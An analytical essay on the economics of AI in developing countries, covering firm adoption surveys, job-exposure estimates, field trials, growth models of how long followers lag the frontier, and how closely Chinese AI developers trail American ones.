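In 2026 the World Bank surveyed about 4,200 firms on their use of AI: 1,355 in India, 777 in Nigeria, 603 in Mexico, 392 in the United States, 360 each in Kenya and Thailand, and 358 in Jordan. All were registered businesses with at least five employees, in manufacturing, construction or services. The last column of the table is a simple average of the six developing countries, so Jordan counts as much as India. An AI agent is a program that carries out a series of steps on its own.

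| Share of firms that use | Size of firm | United States | Six developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot | All | 34% | 20% |
| | 5–19 workers | 24% | 17% |
| | 20 or more workers | 51% | 27% |
| AI agents or AI process automation | All | 24% | 10% |
| | 5–19 workers | 14% | 8% |
| | 20 or more workers | 42% | 14% |

Small firms in the six countries are not far behind small American firms in using AI. The gap is wider among larger firms and for more difficult uses. Larger American firms are three times as likely as their counterparts to use agents or automation. Comin and Mestieri found the same pattern with older technologies. Income doesn't fully explain the differences between countries, though. Firms in Kenya and Nigeria use AI about as much as American firms, and more than firms in Mexico and Thailand, which are much richer countries. Even among Nigerian firms that keep their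 records mainly by hand, 21% use AI in some form, usually a chatbot on a phone.

Firms use AI to look up and summarize information, draft and translate text, and deal with customers, and some use it to analyse data or write software. Those that don't use it most often say that they know too little about it or that it costs too much. Management matters as well. A firm with better management practices than the median is about 17 percentage points more likely to use AI. Productivity matters much less, since a firm with twice another's output per worker is only about one point more likely to use it. (The World Bank's text makes this link sound far stronger, but the regression behind it uses the logarithm of productivity.)

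The survey leaves out most of the workforce. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. Figures from different surveys also aren't directly comparable. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives a rate of 17–20% for American businesses in early 2026, about half the World Bank's figure for chatbots alone. The World Bank's *How AI travels* reports that roughly 40% of some 2,200 firms in emerging markets were using AI in June 2025, but all the firms surveyed had backing from international investors.

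Using AI doesn't necessarily raise a firm's output, even in rich countries. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but the managers reported only small effects on productivity and employment. The World Bank cites a slightly more positive study of 12,000 European firms, which found that adopting AI had raised output per worker by 4%.

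### Which jobs AI could change

Generative AI could automate about 4.5% of existing jobs in developing countries and 14.2% in high-income ones, according to the World Bank. It could make workers more productive in another 16.2% of jobs in developing countries. The equivalent for high-income countries is 18.7%, according to the press release for the same report, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). Developing countries thus appear to have nearly as much to gain from AI as high-income ones, with a much smaller share of jobs at risk.

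Economists call such figures exposure estimates. These rest on *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026). Researchers take 3,123 tasks from an international list of 436 occupations and score each by how far generative AI could do it. They then look at each occupation's average score and how much its task scores vary.

A data-entry clerk might have four tasks, which score 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The average is high and the scores are close together, so AI could do most of the job. A nurse's tasks might score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. AI could take over some of the paperwork, leaving the nurse more time for the rest of the job. The workers in each kind of job are then added up, so a country with 4% of its workers in jobs like the clerk's and 15% in jobs like the nurse's would have 4% of jobs open to automation and 15% open to improvement. Rich countries have more jobs like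 the clerk's because they have more offices.

The scores measure what the software could do, not whether anyone will pay for it or use it well, so they are not forecasts. Jobs in high-income countries are only about three times as exposed as those in low-income ones, while the gap in ChatGPT use is roughly 35-fold. Each occupation has the same score everywhere, and the scores draw heavily on Polish data about what people in each job do, which may not describe the work of a bookkeeper in Lagos well. The scores also go out of date as AI improves. In the World Bank's scenarios for 2035, a quarter of workers in low- and middle-income countries are in exposed jobs if progress is moderate, but more than half are if AI learns to do routine manual work.

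Job losses from AI may also come before the gains. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that Gmyrek and colleagues describe developing countries as having a "small buffer, big bottlenecks". People whose jobs AI could automate often work in offices with an internet connection, so they can lose work quickly, while those AI could help often have no reliable connection. If only a quarter of the 16.2% whom AI could help were able to use it, slightly fewer workers would stand to gain than are at risk.

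### A business adviser on WhatsApp

Experiments are a better guide to AI's effect on output. Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. A randomly chosen half got access through WhatsApp to GPT-4, which was instructed to act as a Kenyan business adviser. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version of the study, reports that the adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But it lowered the performance of businesses that had been doing badly by nearly 10%, and may have raised that of businesses that had been doing well by more than 15%.

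If the two groups were the same size, those effects would average to a 2.5% gain, too small to detect among a few hundred businesses with fluctuating earnings. The researchers present the gain for the stronger businesses only as a possibility, and the evidence for a gap between the groups is stronger.

Both groups asked the adviser similar questions and got similar answers, but they followed different advice. Cutting prices may be sensible for a shop with unsold stock piling up and ruinous for one with thin margins, so someone has to judge whether the advice fits the shop. Otis and colleagues concluded that the weaker owners lacked the judgment to filter out generic or misleading advice. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model would probably give better advice, but the results would still depend on what owners told it about their business and what they did with the answer.

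Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found nearly the opposite in a study of customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, whose employer had introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. The agents' output rose by 15%, and the newest and least skilled gained most. Support agents have one narrow job and can tell from a customer's anger when a suggestion is bad, whereas the Kenyan owners had to choose among many possible changes and might not learn for months whether they had chosen well.

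Training can help firms choose better. The World Bank describes an experiment with more than 500 start-ups from middle- and high-income countries, in which some founders attended workshops on how other young companies had reorganized their work around AI. Those founders found 44% more uses for AI than the others, completed 12% more tasks, and had 1.9 times the revenue. I'd be cautious about the revenue figure, since a few very successful start-ups can dominate a group's average, and start-up founders are hardly typical business owners. The result still fits the Kenyan one, because the workshops taught founders what to do with AI.

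The clearest gains from AI in a poor country are in school maths. In Ghana, pupils used an AI maths tutor called Rori by text message, on basic phones, for two half-hour sessions a week. Over eight months they learned nearly a full school year's worth of extra maths, at a cost of about $5 each. If that holds up on a larger scale, it is remarkably cheap, though any effect on output will take years to appear.

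### Scarce expertise or scarce judgment

Some economists expect follower countries to gain most from AI because they have too few doctors, teachers, agronomists and experienced managers, and training more takes decades. In a village with no clinic, a chatbot may be the only source of medical advice, whereas a patient in a rich country could have seen a doctor. AI can also let a nurse screen medical images that used to need a specialist. Evidence from narrow tasks supports this view. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026) collects studies of programmers in which AI raised the productivity of junior developers by 21–67% and that of senior ones by 7–26%.

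The opposing argument is that AI most benefits people and firms that already have skills and good organization. Chinese firms gained more from AI if they were large or already productive, or were in provinces with good digital networks, developed financial systems and competitive markets. The Kenyan trial also supports this argument. Gambacorta and colleagues add that the juniors' advantage applies only within a narrow task. Across a whole job, junior workers may do more of the routine work that AI can take over, and so may lose the jobs in which they would have gained experience.

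Imam and Temple left open which side is right. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, AI that stands in for missing expertise would raise θ most in the countries where θ is lowest. In the same model, AI that multiplies existing expertise would at best raise θ by the same proportion everywhere, leaving the ratio between countries unchanged.

So far the evidence favours the second view for running a business and the first view for narrow tasks where mistakes soon become obvious. Much of the work in poor countries involves running a business, because so many people there have their own small business or farm. A trial in which struggling shops or farms gained as much from AI as successful ones would be a good reason to change this conclusion, and testing this would be fairly cheap.

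### Tools made for somewhere else

A tool can also fail because it was developed for a different place. Researchers linked to the University of Oxford used British hospital records to build a model that identifies emergency patients who might have Covid-19. Its accuracy fell sharply when they tried it on data from two hospitals in Vietnam, where the patients were different. In Thailand, Google Health's tool for detecting diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the photographs that nurses took, because clinics were not lit like the places where the training images came from. The tool was meant to speed up screening, but the rejections created a bottleneck. Nurses then went through the written histories of the affected patients and sent home those who seemed unlikely to have the disease.

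This is another case of inappropriate technology, but the mismatch is harder to spot than a tractor that is too big for a farmer's field, because a chatbot's bad advice reads as well as its good advice.

Adapting an existing model to local conditions costs far less than building one. A developer can connect the model to a database of local documents to use in its answers. The city of Buenos Aires did this with Boti, its WhatsApp chatbot, to help people with more than 1,300 government procedures. Further training on local examples costs more, and trying to add a new language costs more still.

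The small AI that the World Bank recommends includes models that can run on a phone as well as larger ones that people can reach by voice call or text message. Nuru, an app that diagnoses crop disease from a photograph of a leaf, works without an internet connection and did better than agricultural advisers at spotting diseased plants. Cough Against TB, which an Indian non-profit built with the national tuberculosis programme, listens to a person's cough and flags about nine in ten of those who need a proper test. (That figure leaves out false alarms, and an app that flagged everyone would catch ten in ten.)

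Thousands of such projects exist, and many never get beyond the pilot stage. Governments often buy AI as a one-time purchase, although it needs maintenance and regular testing. They also have little evidence to guide their choices. A review of research on AI in health care found 9,762 studies, but only 57 had tested a tool for front-line staff with real patients and providers in a poor setting. Only 17 of those could show whether the tool had caused any change in health, quality of care or efficiency.

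A pilot can also succeed for reasons that don't last, such as a good connection at the chosen clinics or an engineer on call. In Mali, making an ordinary mobile app for community health workers more reliable, without adding AI or any other new features, more than doubled the workers' chances of completing the minimum number of home visits.

### What preparedness is worth

Economists estimate AI's effect on a whole economy by adding up its effects on tasks. In simplified form,

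TFP gain ≈ e × u × s

where e is the share of output that comes from tasks AI could help with, u is the share of those tasks in which firms actually use it, and s is the cost it saves there. Suppose that in a rich country e is 30%, u is 40% and s is 15%, and in a poor country e is 20%, u is 20% and s is the same. The rich country gains 1.8% and the poor one 0.6%. Part of that threefold difference comes from e, which is 1.5 times as high in the rich country, but more of it comes from u, which is twice as high.

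The World Bank reports that, across 52 countries, the expected gain from AI is more than twice as large in advanced economies as in developing ones. It attributes about two-thirds of the difference to adoption and one-third to the mix of jobs. The size of the gain is much less certain. Acemoglu estimates 0.66% over ten years for the United States, or about 0.07% a year. Other researchers estimate 0.3–0.9% a year for rich economies, partly because they assume that AI can help with more tasks.

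In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. After ten years, output would be about 26% higher than without AI in advanced economies and about 8% higher in developing ones. Developing countries would still grow faster, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 to 1.3 percentage points a year. These figures don't support, for whole economies, the suggestion in the Bank's press release that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. That may be true of particular services, such as maths tutoring. The scenario holds adoption at current rates, and followers would gain more if their firms caught up.

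Gambacorta and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements used the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index to estimate how much preparation adds to growth. The index scores 174 countries between 0 and 1, giving equal weight to four areas: digital infrastructure; skills and labour-market policy; innovation and openness to trade; and regulation. They estimate that, in the short run, the same improvement in the index adds about 0.6 percentage points to growth in advanced economies but only 0.45 in emerging ones, which have less office work and more farming.

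For the longer run, they report a simulation of 70 countries in which AI raises American TFP by 0.5% a year for ten years, and other countries benefit according to their industries and preparedness. If preparedness doesn't change, output in advanced economies rises by over two percentage points more than in the others. If every country closes half its preparedness gap with the United States, the difference falls to less than one point.

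Halving the gap in preparedness would therefore remove more than half of the difference in gains. But the simulation assumes that better-prepared countries get more out of AI, so it can't be evidence that they do. The preparedness index has the same weakness as Imam and Temple's measure of human capital. Rich countries score well on nearly everything in it, and a poor country that built data networks and passed AI laws would raise its score without acquiring the rest of what makes rich countries productive. The simulation also assumes that everyone foresees the gains perfectly, but some firms can't yet tell which AI tools work.

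### Call centres and back offices

India and the Philippines have the most to lose from AI in the near term because they sell office work to foreign companies. The World Bank estimates that the Philippine outsourcing industry employs about 1.3 million people, under 3% of the country's workers. A small sector can still contribute a lot to growth. In Kenya, information technology, finance and professional services provided 2% of jobs between 2006 and 2019 but 19% of economic growth.

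AI could increase or reduce outsourcing. If an assistant lets each agent handle 15% more calls, a call centre needs 15% more calls to keep all its staff. Lower costs might bring in that much business, since companies that answered their own phones might now send the work abroad. Or a client might replace the agents with software and send nothing. Some studies of trade in services have found that AI increases outsourcing, others that it reduces it, and the rest have found no measurable difference.

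The most recent evidence is more worrying. One large online platform for freelancers reported that the number of jobs going to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, with the largest losses in occupations that AI can easily replace. In South Asia, monthly job listings fell by about 20% in the white-collar occupations where AI can most easily replace people. Hiring slowed most at the local branches of multinational companies, which can easily move work between countries, and least at firms with no foreign customers. Gambacorta and colleagues also cite early signs of harm in Indian and Philippine call centres.

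These figures count jobs on offer, and the number of people employed changes more slowly. Suppose that 30% of a call centre's staff leave each year and the company normally replaces them all. If it hires 20% fewer people and dismisses nobody, its workforce shrinks by 6% in the first year and eventually settles at 80% of its old size. Total employment can look healthy for a while, and school-leavers and new graduates feel the change first. Freelance work is also a poor guide to the rest of the industry, because clients can drop a freelancer after one job, whereas call centres work under longer contracts and some customers still insist on talking to a person.

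Most poor countries sell few such services, and in a study of job advertisements in 84 economies, ChatGPT's release had no significant effect on hiring outside high-income countries. But AI may prevent poor countries from creating the jobs they had hoped for in the exportable services that Amodio and colleagues recommended. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have already set themselves up as regional centres for exporting services. Youth unemployment is above 25% in some countries in their region, and many of the unemployed are graduates.

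## What happens to the gap if AI speeds up growth at the frontier?

If AI makes the leading economies grow much faster, followers will fall further behind in income, at least for a time, even if they adopt the same technologies after a constant delay. The gap will be larger if the leaders grow faster or the delay is longer. The delay could be under a year for work that a chatbot can do, and well over ten years for work that needs robots and reliable power.

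Suppose a follower's income is always what the leader's was ten years ago. If both grow at 2% a year, the leader is 1.22 times as rich as the follower (1.02^10). At 18% a year, the leader is 5.2 times as rich (1.18^10). The follower is ten years behind in both cases, but the leader's income grows much more in those ten years at the faster rate.

### A model of takeoff and delay

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) works out how large this effect could be. Coefficient Giving is a large American grant-maker, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, gives the mathematics. In the model, output is

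Y = (K/f)^f · (A·L/(1−f))^(1−f)

where K is machines, L is workers, A is the productivity of each worker, and f is the share of all tasks that machines do. Because f is also the exponent on machines, it determines how much an economy gains by adding more of them. Doubling the machines raises output by 32% if f is 0.4, by 87% if f is 0.9, and by 100% if f is 1. An economy can build machines out of its own output, but it can't do the same with workers, so growth speeds up as f rises.

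At full automation, growth equals the share of output invested times what a dollar of machines produces in a year, minus the share of machines that wears out each year. Latham-Proença takes a growth rate of 18% a year from a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In their scenario, people invest 56% of output, a dollar of machines produces 50 cents a year, and a tenth of the machines wear out (0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18). If people invested only a quarter of output in the same machines, growth would be 2.5%.

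In the model, machines get steadily cheaper, and a firm automates a task once a machine can do it for less than a person. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so f follows an S-shaped curve, which takes 15 years in the frontier economies. Latham-Proença allows a few years for digital work and about ten more for power plants, factories and the reorganization of firms, but says the total is only a loose guess.

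The follower's curve is the same one, D years later:

f_follower(t) = f_frontier(t − D), with D = h · log₂(cost disadvantage)

Here h is the number of years machine costs take to halve, and the cost disadvantage is how many times higher the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is in the follower economy than at the frontier. Coefficient Giving compares a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000 a year with one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who costs $2,000. Suppose that, with the tools they have, three workers in Lilongwe do as much as one in Seattle. A robot that replaces the Seattle worker then pays for itself in Seattle once it costs less than $65,000 a year, and in Lilongwe once it costs less than $6,000. If its cost halves every three years, it becomes worth using in Lilongwe about ten years later than in Seattle. Latham-Proença's main case is similar, with a tenfold disadvantage and the same halving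 time, and also gives a lag of ten years (3 × log₂ 10).

Latham-Proença also estimates a lag of about ten years from the historical record. In Comin and Mestieri's work, slow adopters received computers, mobile phones and the internet six to eight years after fast adopters, and Latham-Proença adds a few years for lighter use. That addition may be too small, because it is based on intensity of use outside the West being 47% of the Western level rather than about 36%.

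### A fifth of the income

The model covers the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, whose average income is about $4,200. China counts as part of the frontier. AI adds 16 percentage points to growth once automation is complete, so after 25 years the ten-year lag leaves their income at about a fifth of what it would have been with no lag (a ratio of e^(0.16 × 10), or 4.95).

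The gap opens slowly at first. By the model's equations, income without the lag is 1.4 times as high as with it after ten years, 2.7 times after fifteen and almost five times after twenty-five. By then, income per head is roughly $108,000 without the lag and $22,000 with it. If AI added nothing to growth, it would be only about $7,800, so in this scenario even a late follower ends up with almost three times the income it would have had without AI.

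Coefficient Giving estimates that each year cut from the lag would be worth $42.6 trillion in today's money, more than a third of the world's annual output. The estimate supports the organization's own work, since it makes grants to speed up growth in poor countries, but it has published a calculator that lets readers change the assumptions.

After year 25, nothing in the model closes or widens the gap. Coefficient Giving describes four possible continuations. In a plateau, growth stays high everywhere and the fivefold gap remains. In a fade, the boost from AI wears off at the frontier first, and followers catch up while still receiving it. In a singularity, frontier growth keeps accelerating and the gap keeps widening. In a convergence, followers grow faster than the frontier until the gap closes. Convergence would require growth to come mainly from ideas that anyone can copy for free, but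 in the model it comes mainly from machines that someone has to buy.

### When the lag itself can change

The constant lag is an assumption. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a country settles further behind when the frontier grows faster. Its long-run position, q*, is proportional to [1/(ρ + g_W)]^(1/ε), where g_W is the frontier's growth rate. Faster frontier growth raises the interest rate, which makes future profits from a new technique worth less today. Firms therefore adopt less until the country has fallen far enough behind for copying to become cheaper.

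Acemoglu and colleagues don't apply their formula to an AI takeoff, but doing so is simple. If ρ is 2% and frontier growth rises from 2% to 5%, ρ + g_W rises from 4% to 7%. With ε = 1, the country's relative income falls to 57% of its former level (4/7). With ε = 2, it falls to 76%, because being behind helps more when ε is higher. If frontier growth rises to 18%, the figures are 20% and 45%.

In this model, faster frontier growth shortens the lag in years but widens the income gap. A country with half the frontier's income is about 35 years behind when the frontier grows at 2%. If the frontier grows at 5% and ε = 1, the country settles at 29% of the frontier's income, about 25 years behind. With a constant lag of 35 years, it would have settled at 18%. So if backwardness makes copying easier, assuming a constant lag overstates the fall in relative income but still gets the direction right.

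A country could hold its position relative to the frontier if its absorptive capacity, θ, rose by 75% (a factor of 7/4), whatever the value of ε. Improving schools and courts enough to achieve this would be hard. AI might provide part of the increase if it can replace missing expertise, but the evidence from firms in poor countries is mixed.

### How cheap AI shortens the lag

A halving time of three years is far too slow for AI software. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Getting 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

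They also compare this with the rates at which other technologies got cheaper. The lags in the table come from putting those rates into Latham-Proença's formula, with the same tenfold cost disadvantage throughout. They are new calculations that neither Epoch AI nor Latham-Proença has endorsed.

| Technology | Time for the cost to halve | Lag with a tenfold cost disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| AI of a given ability, on average | 3 months | 11 months |
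| AI of a given ability, two years after it first appears | 5 months | 1.5 years |
| Computing power | 1.6 years | 5 years |
| Latham-Proença's main case | 3 years | 10 years |
| Lithium batteries | 5 years | 16 years |
| Electricity, in the century to 1973 | 15 years | 48 years |

Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which prices fell 3.2-fold and 24.5-fold a year on two maths tests, and another in which they fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Those rates give lags of four months to two years, still far shorter than ten years.

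However, the lag in actual use is already longer than 11 months. At last year's pace, the share of people using generative AI in developing countries will take three to four and a half years to reach the present share in rich ones. Many chatbots are free, so price evidently isn't the main obstacle. The formula also leaves out everything a firm pays for besides the model, such as connecting it to the firm's records and checking its work. Those costs fall much more slowly than the price of AI, so 11 months is better read as the shortest plausible lag than as a forecast.

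Followers would not get the same benefit from AI even if they adopted it after only a short lag, because their workers do a different mix of tasks. Gmyrek and colleagues found that workers in developing countries do substantially fewer of the non-routine analytical tasks that generative AI mainly targets, even in occupations that look highly exposed. The lag model assumes that frontier and follower economies have the same mix of tasks.

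### Robots, power and finance

Most of what a poor country produces involves physical work, and the machines for it must be manufactured, shipped, installed and repaired. Better AI can make a robot more capable at almost no extra cost, but it doesn't make the motors and steel 13 times cheaper each year. If installed robots fell in price as fast as lithium batteries, a country with a tenfold cost disadvantage would lag by 16 years. Low wages make the disadvantage larger, as they did for the Indian factories whose workers were still cheaper than a half-price robot.

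Power supply takes even longer to expand. Robots and servers need steady electricity, and a factory that runs its own diesel generator pays for fuel every hour it operates. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note on a workshop of AI experts and economists, lists energy and grid capacity among the main limits on productivity gains, even with rapid progress at the frontier.

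Finance could lengthen the lag during the takeoff. If machines earn more in rich countries, investors will move money there, and firms in poor countries will pay higher interest on the robots they buy. In the model, higher interest raises the cost disadvantage, and each doubling of that disadvantage adds three years to the lag at the main halving time.

The model's fivefold gap depends on robots. If AI automates only office work, physical tasks become the bottleneck and frontier growth levels off well below 18%. Followers could then specialize in physical goods for export, since they have plenty of young workers. Coefficient Giving concedes that its main point is much less important if physical work isn't automated.

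A fast takeoff is also hard to reconcile with a long lag. When machine costs fall faster, the takeoff and the lag shorten in proportion. If costs halved every 18 months instead of every three years, the frontier's transition would take about 7.5 years, the lag would be five years, and the final income gap would be 2.2-fold instead of fivefold. Someone who expects AI to automate the whole economy within a few years therefore needs a separate reason to expect followers to lag by a decade. Shortages are one such reason, because if the world could build only so many robots a year, manufacturers would sell them first to customers in high-wage countries.

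### Other models of AI and divergence

*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, an earlier IMF working paper by Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. It treats AI as a rise in the productivity of "robots", a kind of capital that closely substitutes for labour. In its model, rich and poor countries differ fundamentally only in their level of TFP, but that is enough for their incomes to diverge. Higher TFP means higher wages, which give the rich country a reason to use more robots from the start, so it gains more when robots improve.

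If capital can cross borders, it flows from the poor country to the rich one, and the poor country's output falls for a time. In a version where robots replace only unskilled workers, the poor country may lose permanently, because robots abroad make the same goods it exports and lower their price relative to its imports. This differs from the lag model, in which followers only gain later. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz reached a similar conclusion in 2021, according to the ChatGDP blog's version of the Coefficient Giving post. They stressed the same fall in relative export prices and the risk that AI would erode poor countries' comparative advantage.

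More recent IMF papers mostly reach the same conclusion. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, find that AI widens income gaps between countries, and that better preparation and access to data would reduce these gaps but not eliminate them. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, expect a temporary but possibly long divergence. In their model, advanced economies adopt AI early and grow faster immediately, while emerging economies adopt it late and face higher costs of capital in the meantime. Reforms that improve skills and productivity lead to earlier adoption and larger gains.

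The poorest countries may also get stuck rather than follow the frontier with a lag. Suzusho (2026), in *AI Investment and Economic Growth*, assumes that AI becomes viable only above a minimum level of investment. AI investment and skills each make the other more worthwhile, so expectations matter, and similar countries can end up with one above the minimum and the other stuck below it. Responding to a draft of the Coefficient Giving post, Rasmus Andersen made a similar objection based on history. He argued that many followers never completed earlier transitions, as the patchy spread of electricity shows, and that the few that reached the frontier started with low-wage exports, which automation may now close off.

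Latham-Proença accepts that it is probably too optimistic to expect the poorest countries to follow the same curve a few years later. Imam and Temple's work supports this, finding that countries with little human capital take more than twice as long as others to leave the lowest productivity group. Differences of that size are hard to represent with one lag for 5.4 billion people.

The main counterargument is that AI could shorten the lag by supplying scarce expertise, as in Coefficient Giving's example of a Nigerian chemical plant that can't find enough engineers. Followers might also gain if rich countries restrict AI and poorer ones don't. Barhoumi and colleagues expect more political resistance in advanced economies, where more workers are exposed to AI. Coefficient Giving thinks neither effect is strong enough to outweigh low wages, costly capital and missing complements.

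### How much faster might the frontier grow?

Most economists expect AI to add much less growth than the 16 extra points in the main case. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho contrast Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2% to American output over ten years with predictions that world output could grow by more than 30% a year. Among the 2023 forecasts collected in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), economists at Goldman Sachs expected an extra 1.5 points of growth a year, and Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek expected an extra 2.8. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has three scenarios. AI adds less than half a point to growth by 2030 in the modest one, and the other two involve substantial and extreme change.

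The table applies the lag model's formula, e^(boost × lag), to these figures and to Latham-Proença's growth rates for partial and full automation. It shows how many times higher a follower's income would be without the lag, once the full boost has reached both economies.

| Extra growth from AI | Points a year | 1-year lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest scenario (Korinek and colleagues) | 0.5 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
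| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | 1.02 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 | 1.03 | 1.32 | 1.75 |
| Half of human tasks automated | 5.7 | 1.06 | 1.77 | 3.1 |
| Three-quarters automated | 10.1 | 1.11 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| All automated | 16 | 1.17 | 4.95 | 25 |

If AI raises frontier growth by 1.5 percentage points or less, even a ten-year lag lowers a follower's income by less than 15%, and the quality of its schools and roads matters far more. A one-year lag lowers its income by at most about 15%, even if everything is automated. A gap on the scale of the Industrial Revolution requires both a large boost to growth and a long lag.

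Economists have underestimated AI before, and its recent progress makes large boosts to growth more plausible than they seemed in 2023. It is much less clear whether those boosts would come with ten-year adoption lags, since lags that long apply to physical machinery and the fastest progress has been in software.

### What would settle it

A takeoff on the model's scale would probably show up early in investment, because the machines have to be built before they can produce. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, people eventually invest more than half of output, though a smaller share could support the same growth if machines were more productive or lasted longer. Interest rates should also rise in advance, because lenders expect borrowers to become richer. Barhoumi and colleagues find little sign in real interest rates that investors expect extremely rapid growth soon.

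The lag is best measured by comparing firms' use of the most demanding kinds of AI. In the World Bank's 2026 survey, 24% of American firms used AI agents or process automation, against 10% in six developing countries. If those six reach 24% by 2028, their lag is about two years, and if they get there only in the mid-2030s, it is close to the one Latham-Proença assumes. Use in follower countries could also level off below the frontier, which would be a ceiling rather than a lag. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, find that AI use in developing economies has so far spread little beyond a small group of professionals. If use keeps growing within that group but stalls outside it, that would point to a ceiling.

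For physical work, the figure to watch is the full cost of an installed robot, including programming and maintenance, in places where labour costs under $2 an hour. If factories there start buying robots in large numbers within a few years of Chinese factories, ten years is too long an estimate of the lag. If firms in those countries face more expensive credit while investment booms in the United States and China, capital is flowing from poorer to richer countries, as Alonso and colleagues predicted, and the lag is likely to lengthen.

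## How close behind can followers stay in building AI?

China's AI developers are roughly three to eight months behind the best publicly available American models, depending on who measures and how. No other follower economy seems to be as close. Chinese developers have done this with a small fraction of America's computing power, by learning from what the leaders publish and sell and by renting American chips in other countries. Renting became much harder in November 2026.

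Developing a frontier AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months, skilled engineers and a great deal of data, while using a chatbot takes only a phone and an internet connection. The United States leads in building models but is a follower in using them.

### What a follower can copy

As with railways, a follower in AI can skip most of the leader's failed experiments. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and kept its training method secret. About four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. DeepSeek also published its method, so other developers didn't have to rediscover it.

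R1 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. A company in Vietnam can adapt such a model to its own needs, but it doesn't get full instructions for building one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the full recipe for its training data.

Followers can also learn from models they can't download. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If the weaker model solves a certain kind of maths problem one time in twenty, training it on its own attempts requires a way to pick out the good ones. The stronger model supplies good solutions from the start. Distillation helps a follower get closer to the stronger model but is much less help in overtaking it.

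Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report by The Information that DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that the gap with the best American models was three to six months, and thought it could widen to nine if distillation became impossible. Anthropic and OpenAI have policed distillation far more aggressively since September. Chinese researchers say the newest American models leave a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts.

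Waiting also helps, because the cost of a given level of ability falls quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the abilities of frontier models within a year.

Followers need physical chips and data centres, and they can't distill a model that its owner hasn't released. Leading companies also learn from their customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could train continuously on user feedback, and stresses that revenue pays for the next round of investment. A developer that gives its model away gets less feedback and less revenue.

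### Three months or eight

The model lag is the time by which a developer's or country's best model trails the best one elsewhere. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag of an open-weight model by finding the first day when a publicly available closed model scored as high on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on 3 December 2026, against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude had reached Kimi's score 93 days before, so the lag was about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

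Chinese companies release the weights of many of their best models, so economists and officials often use the lag of open-weight models as a stand-in for China's. Ergo's lag doesn't mean that America trails China, since American companies keep their best models closed.

The figure also depends on the date used. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. But Moonshot had been selling access since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Counting from then, Kimi matched the earlier Claude within 52 days.

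The same lag in months means a larger capability gap when AI is improving faster. Using data from the evaluation group METR on how long a task AI can complete half the time, Mozilla put open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. That task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If it doubled twice as fast, the same lag would mean tasks about three times as long. Mozilla's trend lines show open models improving faster and would close the gap in about eleven months, but Epoch AI's general index suggests the gap is widening, with an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

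The American government's testing centre, CAISI, arrived at a much longer lag. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts that model eight months behind in April 2026, although on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen for itself it looked only two months behind. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

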